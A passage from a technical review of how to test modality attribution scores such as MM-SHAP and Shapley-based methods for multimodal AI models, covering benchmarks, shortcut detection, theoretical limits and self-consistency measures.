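Hasić, Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to whole modalities in *Which Modality Decides?*. Each input pairs an image of a coloured handwritten digit with a text record containing a number chosen independently of the digit. They trained an image-dependent classifier to report the digit and a text-dependent classifier to report the number. The image-dependent classifier is 95.4% accurate, and it must be using the image because the text contains no information about the digit. The text-dependent classifier is 100% accurate. Each classifier consists of Gemma-3-4B, an open-weight model from Google, and a small network that turns Gemma's final representation into an answer.

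The researchers ran several scoring methods on 100 test inputs per classifier and repeated the calculations with three random seeds. They counted a hit when the modality with the highest score was the right one.

| Method | Image share, image-dependent classifier | Hits | Text share, text-dependent classifier | Hits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 28.0% | 64.6% | 97.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 99.7% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
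| Input×Gradient | 83.9% | 94.3% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| EAGLE | 55.9% | 67.7% | 69.3% | 93.7% |
| MultiViz | 51.7% | 57.3% | 73.5% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Counterfactual method (their own) | 87.7% | 100% | 88.5% | 100% |

Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by how sensitive the output is to small changes in that value. EAGLE searches for the parts of an image that are sufficient or necessary for an answer.

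A method that always picked text would score 0% on the image-dependent classifier and 100% on the text-dependent one. MM-SHAP's scores of 28% and 97% are closer to that pattern than to a correct result on both, while KernelSHAP and Input×Gradient tend to pick the image. Testing only the text-dependent classifier would have made MM-SHAP look nearly perfect.

MM-SHAP's average text share is 55.0% for the image-dependent classifier and 64.6% for the text-dependent one. KernelSHAP's average text share rises from 36.9% to 48.4%. With either method, comparing the two averages correctly shows which classifier relies more on text. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) bases a benchmark on such comparisons, between pairs of models and pairs of inputs. But anyone who uses 50% as the dividing line for a single model could easily pick the wrong modality.

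The number of players and the use of absolute values may explain why MM-SHAP leans towards text, but Hasić and colleagues do not test this. The Shapley formula is unlikely to be the cause, because KernelSHAP estimates the same kind of value and leans the other way. Repeating the experiment with larger and smaller patches, and with signed sums, would show how much each choice affects the scores.

MM-SHAP also gives the image a surprising 35% of the credit in the text-dependent classifier. If the classifier ignored the image completely, the true Shapley value of every patch would be zero. The training guarantees that the classifier uses the text, but not that the image has no effect. InterSHAP gives the image 2.0% and the interaction 6.1%, so the image may have a small effect. Most of the 35% probably comes from sampling error or from the model's reaction to partly masked inputs.

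SHAPE produces one score for the whole dataset, so it has no hit rate. On the text-dependent classifier, it correctly attributes most of the performance to the text (91.6%). On the image-dependent classifier, it attributes 10.0% to the image, 2.2% to the text and 87.8% to the interaction between them. An interaction this large would arise if the classifier failed whenever its text was blank, even though the content of the text made no difference to the right answer. The score might then accurately describe how the model behaves with blank text but still mislead a reader who wants to know which input the answer came from.

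### Counterfactual inputs as the baseline

Hasić and colleagues propose Counterfactual Modality Attribution, a whole-modality game with an unusual baseline. The method replaces the original input with a similar one that the model classifies differently.

1. Two diffusion models, which generate data by gradually restoring corrupted examples, propose edits to the image and the text.
2. The classifier scores the edited inputs, and the search favours those that make the original prediction less likely. This requires the classifier's scores but not its internal weights.
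3. The method accepts an edited input if the predicted class changes and stays changed when a diffusion model adds noise to the image and reconstructs it several times.
4. For each accepted input, the researcher runs the four combinations of original and edited image with original and edited text. The payoff is the log-odds of the original prediction.
5. The researcher averages the payoffs over the accepted inputs and calculates the separate effect of each modality and their interaction.

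Suppose the log-odds are 4.0 for the original input, 3.5 with only the text edited, −2.0 with only the image edited and −3.0 with both edited. Restoring the original image to the fully edited input raises the log-odds by 6.5, and restoring the original text instead raises them by 1.0. The interaction is 4.0 − 3.5 + 2.0 − 3.0 = −0.5. The three terms add up to 7.0, the difference between the original and the fully edited input. Dividing each term's absolute value by the sum of the absolute values gives the image 81%, the text 13% and the interaction 6%.

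This baseline avoids black images and mask tokens, and the edits show what would have changed the prediction. However, a mixed pair, such as an original image with edited text, may still be unnatural, and the result depends on which edits the search finds. The classifier guides both the proposal and the selection of text edits, but only the selection of image edits. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that this difference can affect the baselines. If no edit found changes the prediction, the method uses the one that came closest and marks the search as unsuccessful.

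The search takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics card, so they recommend it for checking models offline.

### Detecting planted shortcuts

Hasić and colleagues also trained classifiers to use shortcuts. In a digit dataset, a small mark in the corner of the image indicated the digit 0 in 2% of the inputs, and a line of text naming a site indicated the label in another 2%. In OpenI, a collection of chest X-rays with reports, they added a hospital marker to 6% of the images to indicate an abnormal result. They then tested the methods on inputs where the shortcut contradicted the other evidence and the model followed the shortcut.

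For each method, they measured how unusual an input's scores were compared with those of a reference set. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with a shortcut looks more unusual than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.713 | 0.460 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 |
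| MultiViz | 0.681 | 0.675 |
| EAGLE | 0.808 | 0.995 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Counterfactual method | 0.987 | 1.000 |

The X-ray results come from at most 10 cases with the shortcut and 10 without. With groups that small, a score that carried no information would usually have an AUROC between about 0.25 and 0.75, so MM-SHAP's 0.360 is consistent with guessing. A perfect result on 20 X-rays is very unlikely to be luck, but 20 is too few to estimate how often the method would fail in a hospital.

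The counterfactual method's advantage is that it locates the shortcut, which InterSHAP does not do. To measure how well it does this, Hasić and colleagues divided the area where the edited and planted regions overlap by the total area the two cover. The result was 0.97 for the mark on the digits and 0.84 for the hospital marker, compared with 0.56 and 0.15 for the best of the other methods they tested. The search edits one window of the image at a time, so a compact marker is probably an easy target. Evidence spread across both lungs would be harder to locate.

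The choice of test cases also makes detection easier, because the model's reliance on the hospital marker is easy to see in the scores when the marker contradicts the report. In practice, a shortcut usually agrees with the rest of the evidence, which is why the model learned it. Detection also depends on the shortcut being rare. If a model ignores the image for every patient, no patient's scores stand out, so this procedure would miss complete unimodal collapse, although the modality shares themselves might reveal it.

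### When the answer key resembles the score

Hasić and colleagues compared their own method with competing methods that they ran themselves. Token-level scores depend on settings such as the number of coalitions and the patch size, so MM-SHAP or KernelSHAP might have done better with other settings. The tasks are also simple, and the two biased classifiers share an underlying model. The published hit rates leave out a third classifier, which had to report both the digit and the number. It would have been a stricter test, because a score would have to reflect that both inputs were necessary.

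The known answer favours methods that intervene on whole modalities. Hasić and colleagues describe the classifiers' reliance as verified by changing the whole image or the whole text and observing the output. InterSHAP and the counterfactual method calculate their scores from the same kind of intervention. If changing the text does not affect the prediction and changing the image reverses it, both methods will almost certainly identify the image. Simple ablation would probably have done as well. The perfect hit rates of InterSHAP and the counterfactual method are good evidence that their baselines do not distort the result on this task, but they don't show that the methods can divide credit correctly when both modalities matter.

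Hasić and colleagues gradually blanked out the image or masked the text, and the corrupted modality's share fell towards zero. A completely blank modality is the same in all four combinations, so its effect and the interaction must be zero for any model. They acknowledge this, and describe the test as evidence of sensitivity to corruption, not of faithfulness. The results for partial corruption are more informative, because the formula does not fix them. In Kamalov's dementia study, the choice of baseline also guaranteed that the phantom attribution for mean imputation would be zero.

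Hasić and colleagues also applied their method to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases. The average text share was 29.8% for the shortest case descriptions and 52.7% for the longest. They conclude that the method correctly measures a shift towards text. The result is plausible and fits an earlier study of how models use such cases, but there was no known answer to check it against.

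For an ordinary model, researchers can still partly establish which modality matters by restoring a missing one and recording whether the model's answer changes. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) does this for ten vision-language models on four tasks, to check the models' own reports of how much they depend on a modality. The reports underestimated the effect of restoring the modality in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and condition. This intervention is a fair test of the reports because they aren't calculated from it, but it is a weaker test of a whole-modality Shapley value, which researchers calculate from much the same replacements.

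### Known formulas and single patients

Researchers can test a score on a formula instead of a trained network. Amit and colleagues did this with outputs such as X₁ + X₂, X₁ × X₂ and X₁ + 10X₂. Their score uses the unique information in each modality instead of Shapley values. As they expected, it gave the two inputs about equal credit for X₁ + X₂ and X₁ × X₂, and gave X₂ more credit when its coefficient was larger.

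The true contributions in these tests are described as known, but for X₁ + 10X₂ only the ranking is. The inputs are independent and vary equally, so X₁ deserves 1/11 of the credit (about 9%) if credit is proportional to the typical size of each term, but 1/101 (about 1%) if it is proportional to the variance each term adds to the output. We can therefore use a formula to check whether a score ranks two inputs correctly, but we have to choose a definition of contribution before we can judge a percentage.

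Formulas are also useful for finding programming errors. Swift and colleagues added up independent risk scores, which can't interact, and confirmed that their software returned an InterSHAP of less than 10⁻¹⁵. A program that counted only half of each interaction would still return zero here, so a test with a large known interaction, such as their XOR test, is needed as well.

All these tests concern averages or simple cases where one modality is always right. In *Loud or Silent?*, Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) varied the right modality between patients. They simulated data for predicting how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, with features from heart ultrasound and from an electrocardiogram (ECG). The ultrasound was more informative for most patients, but for about 18% it was uninformative and only the ECG could help. They measured contributions by ablation, not Shapley values.

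On average, the method recovered the planted structure. Removing the ultrasound raised the prediction error by 5.5 points and removing the ECG raised it by 1.8, and the ultrasound mattered more in all 12 repetitions. Results for individual patients were less reliable. Bui and colleagues attributed each patient's prediction to the modality whose removal increased the error most. This was the ultrasound for 67% of patients and the ECG for 33%, although the ECG was the only useful source for about 18%. So for at least 15% of patients, the method attributed the prediction to the ECG even though the ultrasound was informative. This can happen by chance, because removing a useful input sometimes moves an inaccurate prediction closer to the truth.

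Bui and colleagues call their validation "circular by construction" because they planted the structure they then recovered. They add that real data provide no known answers for individual patients. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests attribution methods in fully synthetic settings, argues that simple tests, though they may look primitive, let researchers examine a method thoroughly before using it. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers try a method on models with known reliance before analysing the real one. For a multimodal model, that would mean training a separate version to depend on each modality and using the same players, baseline and number of runs as in the planned study.

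### Randomising the weights

Another test doesn't require knowing the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either in all layers at once, in one layer after another until all are random, or in a single layer while the others keep their trained weights. Everything the network learned is in its weights, so an explanation that stays the same after all of them change can't depend on what the network learned.

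A researcher could check a modality share by computing it again for the same model with random weights. If MM-SHAP gives the trained model a text share of 55% and the random one a similar share, the 55% may reflect the number of tokens and patches more than the model's training. The similarity could also be a coincidence, so it would be worth trying several sets of random weights.

A score can change when the model's weights do and still be wrong. MM-SHAP's shares differ between the two Gemma classifiers, but it usually identifies the wrong modality for one of them. Whether a score changes with the weights also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the right object and gave visibly different results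 for a random network.

### Removing the credited inputs and retraining

One way to test a score is to delete the inputs it ranks highest and measure how far accuracy falls, but the fall may occur because the altered inputs are unlike those the model was trained on. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a constant colour. The accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so most of the original loss came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such images, not from missing information.

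ROAR (remove and retrain) tests a score by deleting the pixels it ranks highest from both the training and the test images, training a new network, and comparing its accuracy with the result of deleting random pixels. In a small example with 16 features, only four of them informative, the worst possible ranking put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as these were removed, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. On photographs, the three basic scoring methods tested, which did not include Shapley values, were no better than a random ranking.

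ROAR tests whether the data left after the deletion contain enough information for a new model to predict accurately, which may not show what the original model used. The model in the earlier example reads a scan and ignores a report that always agrees with it, so a correct score gives all the credit to the scan. If a researcher removes the scan and trains a new model, that model will learn to read the report and be just as accurate, so the correct score will look wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can hide a loss of accuracy and suggest removing more inputs until the loss appears. With only two modalities, that means removing the report too, and then any ranking of the two would show the same loss.

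*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR results depend partly on the structure of the data, regardless of how good the model or the explanation is, and warns against using ROAR scores alone to rank explanation methods. Retraining is more useful for deciding whether a hospital could do without a scan than for checking whether its current model uses it.

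## Can a modality contribution be read as an account of the model's reasoning?

"The image contributed 60%" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The output responds to the image, compared with a stated baseline.
2. Changing the image would change the answer.
3. The model used the relevant part of the image.
4. The model reasoned from the image to the answer.

The Shapley calculation can support a claim about how much each modality contributes to a prediction, but not one about how the model reasoned. Two yes/no classifiers show why. The payoff is the probability of "yes", and each classifier answers "yes" when that probability is above 0.50.

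| | Neither input | Image alone | Text alone | Both | Image's Shapley value | Image's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier A | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 60% |
| Classifier B | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 60% |

Without the image, classifier A's probability falls to 0.42 and its answer changes to "no". Classifier B still answers "yes", as it does with neither input. For this baseline, the text-only run is enough to show whether removing the image changes the answer, so no Shapley value is needed. But no run in the table tests a different real picture, which might contradict the text and change classifier B's answer too.

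### Predicting the effect of a different input

People often infer from an attribution how changing an input would affect the prediction, without testing the change. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how this can mislead. A person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so x has a Shapley value of +2. That person might conclude that raising x further would help, but 2 is the highest possible score and any change to x would lower it.

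*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. A method is linear if, whenever a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function, value and baseline.

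Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly, and has only the attributions to go by. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a fall when there is one, and specificity is the chance of recognising a rise. Both refer to the model on which the user's test does worst. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

No test that uses only the attributions can guarantee a better result than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours that the user wants to tell apart.

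The proof works because the attribution depends on the baseline, which may be far from the input being explained. Suppose two models use only the scan, and both output 0.10 for a blank scan and 0.90 for a scan with a 10 mm lesion. With the blank scan as the baseline, the scan's Shapley value is 0.80 for both models. But for a 9 mm lesion, one model still outputs 0.90 and the other outputs 0.40. We therefore can't tell from the Shapley value whether a slightly smaller lesion would change the prediction.

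The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The models under consideration must be flexible enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with different behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for single features and cover groups of features in an appendix. The conditions seem to hold when a whole image is treated as one player, because pixel values are nearly continuous, a black image is far from most photographs, and the model is a neural network. Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness, but the same problem arises. One model can match another's predictions on both a report and a blank page but differ from it when one word of the report is changed.

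The theorem doesn't cover conditional replacement when the modalities are correlated, because conditional replacement isn't linear in the sense the theorem requires. That is no reason to expect it to predict the effect of new inputs any better. It can give credit to a report that the model ignores, as in the earlier example of a scan and a matching report.

A modality share has the same limit as the Shapley values it is calculated from, because the calculation adds no information about the model. The theorem does not cover the effect of switching to the baseline, which the researcher measures directly.

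The result also describes the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that measure the model's local slope sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The features in the image experiments were single pixels, so this is only indirect evidence about whole modalities.

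They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. This can take many runs. In their example, detecting with over 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to the ten pixels of a watermark takes about 20,000 runs, even assuming that the model's output can't change too abruptly. Other questions need only one run, such as whether a patient's prediction changes when their scan is replaced with another patient's.

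Grouping features may avoid some problems with attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features can fail even for simple functions of one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups. However, its method learns which features belong together, whereas attribution by modality puts every pixel in one group, whether or not the model treats those pixels alike.

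### Irrelevant inputs that receive credit

Huang and Marques-Silva criticise Shapley values on logical grounds. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant input can have a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in true-or-false functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs cases in which an irrelevant input has the largest score.

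The same thing can happen with whole modalities. Suppose a sign can be present or absent in the image, and likewise in the text, and all four combinations are equally common. The model's output is as follows.

| | Sign in the text | No sign in the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign in the image | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| No sign in the image | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In an example with the sign in both inputs, the image alone guarantees an output of 0.30, so the image is relevant and the text is not. With marginal replacement, the payoffs are 0.40 with neither input, 0.30 with the image alone, 0.20 with the text alone and 0.30 with both. The image lowers the payoff by 0.10 if it joins first and raises it by 0.10 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is zero. The text's Shapley value is −0.10, so its share is 100%.

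These values are correct as averages over joining orders. They mislead only if we take a Shapley value of zero to mean that the model didn't need the image. We don't know how often trained models behave like this, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* suggests studying which functions have the problem.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) trace these failures to the choice of payoff and keep the Shapley formula. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) lists properties that a better payoff should have. In particular, a feature should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant, and the payoff should work when predictions are labels instead of numbers.

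One payoff that meets these requirements is 1 if the coalition guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the payoff would be 1 with the image alone or with both inputs, and 0 otherwise. The image would then receive all the credit.

According to *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, these corrected payoffs are at least as hard to compute as the usual ones. They may also be too strict for multimodal networks. An image guarantees a prediction only if no possible text would change it, and some strange string of words probably would. Both modalities would then nearly always count as relevant. A payoff of 0 or 1 also leaves out how far the output moved, which is often what the researcher wanted to measure.

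### Do the axioms describe a good explanation?

Kumar and colleagues doubt that a fair division of a payoff is the kind of explanation people want. Part of their argument is that the additivity axiom has little intuitive justification for a model whose inputs interact. The uniqueness of the Shapley value depends on this axiom, because other rules also satisfy the remaining ones.

Their example is a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Suppose the image supplies the number 10 and the text supplies 0.1, so the output is 1. The average output is zero unless both numbers are known, so each modality receives 0.50. But raising the text's number by 1 would raise the output by 10, while raising the image's number by 1 would raise it by only 0.1. An equal division makes sense if we want to know which inputs were necessary, but it doesn't help us decide which one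 to change.

Kumar and colleagues also cite social science research which found that people explain an event by contrasting it with one that did not happen. Someone who asks "Why did the model diagnose pneumonia?" usually has an alternative in mind, such as bronchitis. Shapley values explain the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, which may be an alternative that nobody had in mind. For example, if the baseline is the average output and the model outputs 1 for half of the patients and 0 for the rest, the baseline is 0.5, which no patient receives.

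People also select among causes. In an example that Kumar and colleagues quote, a species of beetle grows long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has at least one of two mutations. People prefer to name the temperature, which is necessary, over either mutation. A beetle with both mutations has the same structure as the glove market, so the temperature receives 0.67 and each mutation 0.17, which matches people's preference. For a beetle with only one of the mutations, the temperature and the mutation receive 0.50 each, although people would still prefer to name the temperature.

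One response is to build causal knowledge into the calculation. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019, drop the symmetry axiom and can use only the orders in which causes join before their effects. If a doctor writes a report after looking at a scan, the scan joins first. This can make the explanation of an outcome more sensible, but it doesn't identify which input the model uses. In the earlier example of a scan and a report that always agree, conditional replacement gives a payoff of 0.50 with neither input and 1 with the scan. The scan therefore gets credit for the whole 0.50 increase and the report gets none, even if the model uses only the report.

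A better defence is that Shapley values explain something narrower than the critics assume. Kumar and colleagues credit Merrick and Taly (2019) with a version of this defence, in which the values explain why the model gave this output instead of the one it gives for a chosen reference input. A researcher might write that the probability of the answer was 0.90 with this picture and question but 0.10 with a black picture and masked words, and that the picture accounts for 0.30 of the difference. That claim is correct and anyone can check it, but this defence gives up the other three readings.

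Attributions are also no safeguard against a dishonest developer, because a model can be built to produce misleading ones.

### The right modality and the wrong evidence

Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a correct prediction may rest on an unreliable clue. They suggest using MM-SHAP to look for groups of examples with very unbalanced shares, especially where the model is highly accurate, because it may be relying on a clue in one modality. This is a reasonable way to find suspicious cases, but the shares can't confirm that the model relied on an unreliable clue, and it may rely on one even when they are balanced.

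*Which Modality Decides?* illustrates the difficulty with a chest X-ray. A classifier predicts pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), although the accompanying report rules it out. The image receives 86.8% of the attribution, the text 12% and their interaction 1.2%. The classifier was relying on a tube visible in the image. When the researchers removed the feature related to the tube, the prediction changed to pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. This reliance can't be inferred from the image share, which could also be high for a good reason, such as a collapsed lung that the report missed.

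Establishing this required editing one part of the image. Token-level Shapley values might also have pointed to the tube, if the estimates were accurate enough. But someone with medical knowledge would still have to decide that a tube is the wrong reason for the diagnosis, because neither the model's outputs nor the values calculated from them contain that judgement.

### Different reasoning behind the same outputs

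Knowing which part of an image mattered still wouldn't reveal how the model got from it to the answer. Two models might both decide whether a number in a picture matches a number in the text, one by reading both numbers and comparing them, the other by looking up the pair in a memorised table. If their outputs are the same for every input, including the baselines, every coalition has the same payoff in both models, so their Shapley values are identical for any choice of payoff, baseline and players.

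A researcher could dismiss the difference between the two models as unimportant in practice if tests on every input showed no effect on the output, but a whole-modality game may involve only four runs. If the memorised table stops at 99, the two models will disagree about larger numbers, and Shapley values calculated from smaller ones don't reveal this. The corrected payoffs and the causal variants don't help, because they too depend only on the model's outputs and the data.

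### Comparing an answer with its explanation

Many current models can describe their own reasoning, so researchers have tried to test whether the description is consistent with the answer. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank introduced CC-SHAP, a score that measures whether the same parts of the input influence both the answer and the explanation.

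The researcher reduces the answer's Shapley values to one number for each part of the input, using the scaling and signed averaging described earlier for generated text. They then do the same for the explanation and compare the two lists. A score of 1 means the lists are identical, 0 means they are uncorrelated, and −1 means they are exact opposites.

The table gives an invented example with two words and one image patch.

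| Part of the input | Answer | First explanation | Second explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word "colour" | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| The word "bus" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A red patch | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first explanation has a cosine similarity of 0.64 and the second 0.09. Both have a text share of 40%, so comparing modality shares would not show this difference.

CC-SHAP is more practical than earlier tests because it needs no edits and gives a graded result. The earlier tests edit the input or the model's written reasoning and check whether the answer changes, which can be hard to decide when the model writes freely. In one such test, Parcalabescu and Frank inserted "trial and error" into a question about where a horse was, and the model's answer changed from "on the sidewalk" to "city intersection", which was more accurate. On tasks with free-form answers, models tended to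 score either 0% or 100% for consistency on these tests.

Parcalabescu and Frank applied it to the four vision-language models whose text shares appear earlier. On the VALSE tests, where the models chose between captions, BakLLaVA and both LLaVA-NeXT models had negative scores and mPLUG-Owl3 had positive ones. On visual questions with free-form answers, BakLLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna also had positive scores. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the negative scores partly to the models using the image more when explaining an answer than when giving it.

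They conclude that most of these models are less self-consistent than models that process only text. The comparison is rough because the text-only models had different tasks. Text-only models also score low in absolute terms. In one group of results for models that reasoned before answering, averages ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. Sampling error may partly explain the low scores, since independent errors in the two lists make them look less alike.

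A high CC-SHAP score does not make an explanation faithful. Suppose the X-ray classifier could write and explained its diagnosis by describing the edge of a collapsed lung. If the tube had prompted both the diagnosis and the description, the inputs' contributions to the diagnosis and to the explanation would be nearly the same, and CC-SHAP would be close to 1. The explanation would still be false, because it doesn't mention the tube.

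A low CC-SHAP score does not make an explanation unfaithful either. To choose caption "A", a model has to produce one letter, which depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. To explain the choice, it has to name objects in the picture. These two outputs should depend on different parts of the input, even when the explanation is faithful. This may be why the scores of two models changed sign between multiple-choice and free-form tasks. Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency and acknowledge that such measures give limited insight into a model's internal workings.

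### Testing what models claim about their inputs

A model's claim about a missing modality is easier to check, because the researcher can supply the modality and observe the effect. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim ran this test in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* on eight open-weight models and two proprietary ones, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

They gave each model one of two inputs and asked for an answer, the answer it would give with both inputs, and whether the input it had was sufficient. They then ran the model with both inputs. There were four tasks. One was to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. Two were mathematical problems from IsoBench, which presents the same problem as text and as a picture. The fourth, GoldenView, used two sets of camera views from a car as the inputs. The table gives the median over the models and the two choices of input.

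| Task | Predicted changes of answer | Actual changes of answer | Actual changes where the model had called its input insufficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| IsoBench, parity of a function | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| IsoBench, maximum flow in a network | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| GoldenView | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |

The models' main failure was that they rarely called their input insufficient. When they did, they were usually right on two of the tasks. Supplying the missing input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of those cases for film genres and 100% for GoldenView.

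When given both inputs, the models were also overconfident in predicting what each would have supported alone. For film genres, they predicted in 48.8% of cases that the plot summary alone would have led to the same answer and the poster alone would not, but this was true in only 25.5%. They predicted that both inputs were needed in 14.3% of cases, but both were actually needed in 38.0%.

Some of the gap depends on the method. A film's genres counted as changed if the model added or dropped a single one, but with a looser rule the median was still 62.9%. The instructions included a sentence allowing the models to repeat an answer if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that sentence raised the predicted changes for two models on film genres from 10.3% to 32.0%, so the wording mattered, but removing it did not close the gap. On IsoBench, the models were right that each version of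 the problem contains all the necessary information, but they failed to predict that they would read the two versions differently. Most of the results come from models answering without extended reasoning, though two small models gave similar results with it.

GoldenView's creators recorded which camera view contains the evidence for each answer. When the models' claims singled out one set of views, that set was correct in 97.3% of cases. When the researchers instead inferred the set from how the models behaved with each set alone, it was correct in 86.9%. A model can therefore be good at naming the relevant evidence but poor at predicting its own answers. As the researchers point out, naming the right view doesn't prove that the answer came from it. GoldenView also has only 55 questions.

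Kamalov's *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* reports the same overconfidence in a proprietary model's summaries for doctors. Such experiments are good evidence about the second reading, which concerns whether the answer would change. They don't establish the fourth, because they compare a model's claims with its outputs and not with the computation that produced those outputs.

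### How people read the scores

Even an accurate score can mislead readers who misunderstand what it measures. Kumar and colleagues describe several studies of this. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists who used interpretability tools, including SHAP. Many misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In 2019, Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a model's predictions were correct.

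Passi and Jackson reported in 2018 that managers at a company judged a model useful because some of its highest-ranked features matched their business intuitions. When other features looked odd, a data scientist reminded them that models use complicated mathematics to find things people may not know or fully understand. By that reasoning, any list of features would have counted in the model's favour.

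Greater transparency doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a 2018 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

These studies concern individual features or whole models, and Kumar and colleagues cite none on modality shares. People may well be more likely to misread a share, because "image 60%" sounds like a measure of how closely the model looked at the picture. An experiment could test this by giving people the shares for classifiers A and B and asking them to predict each classifier's output without the image.
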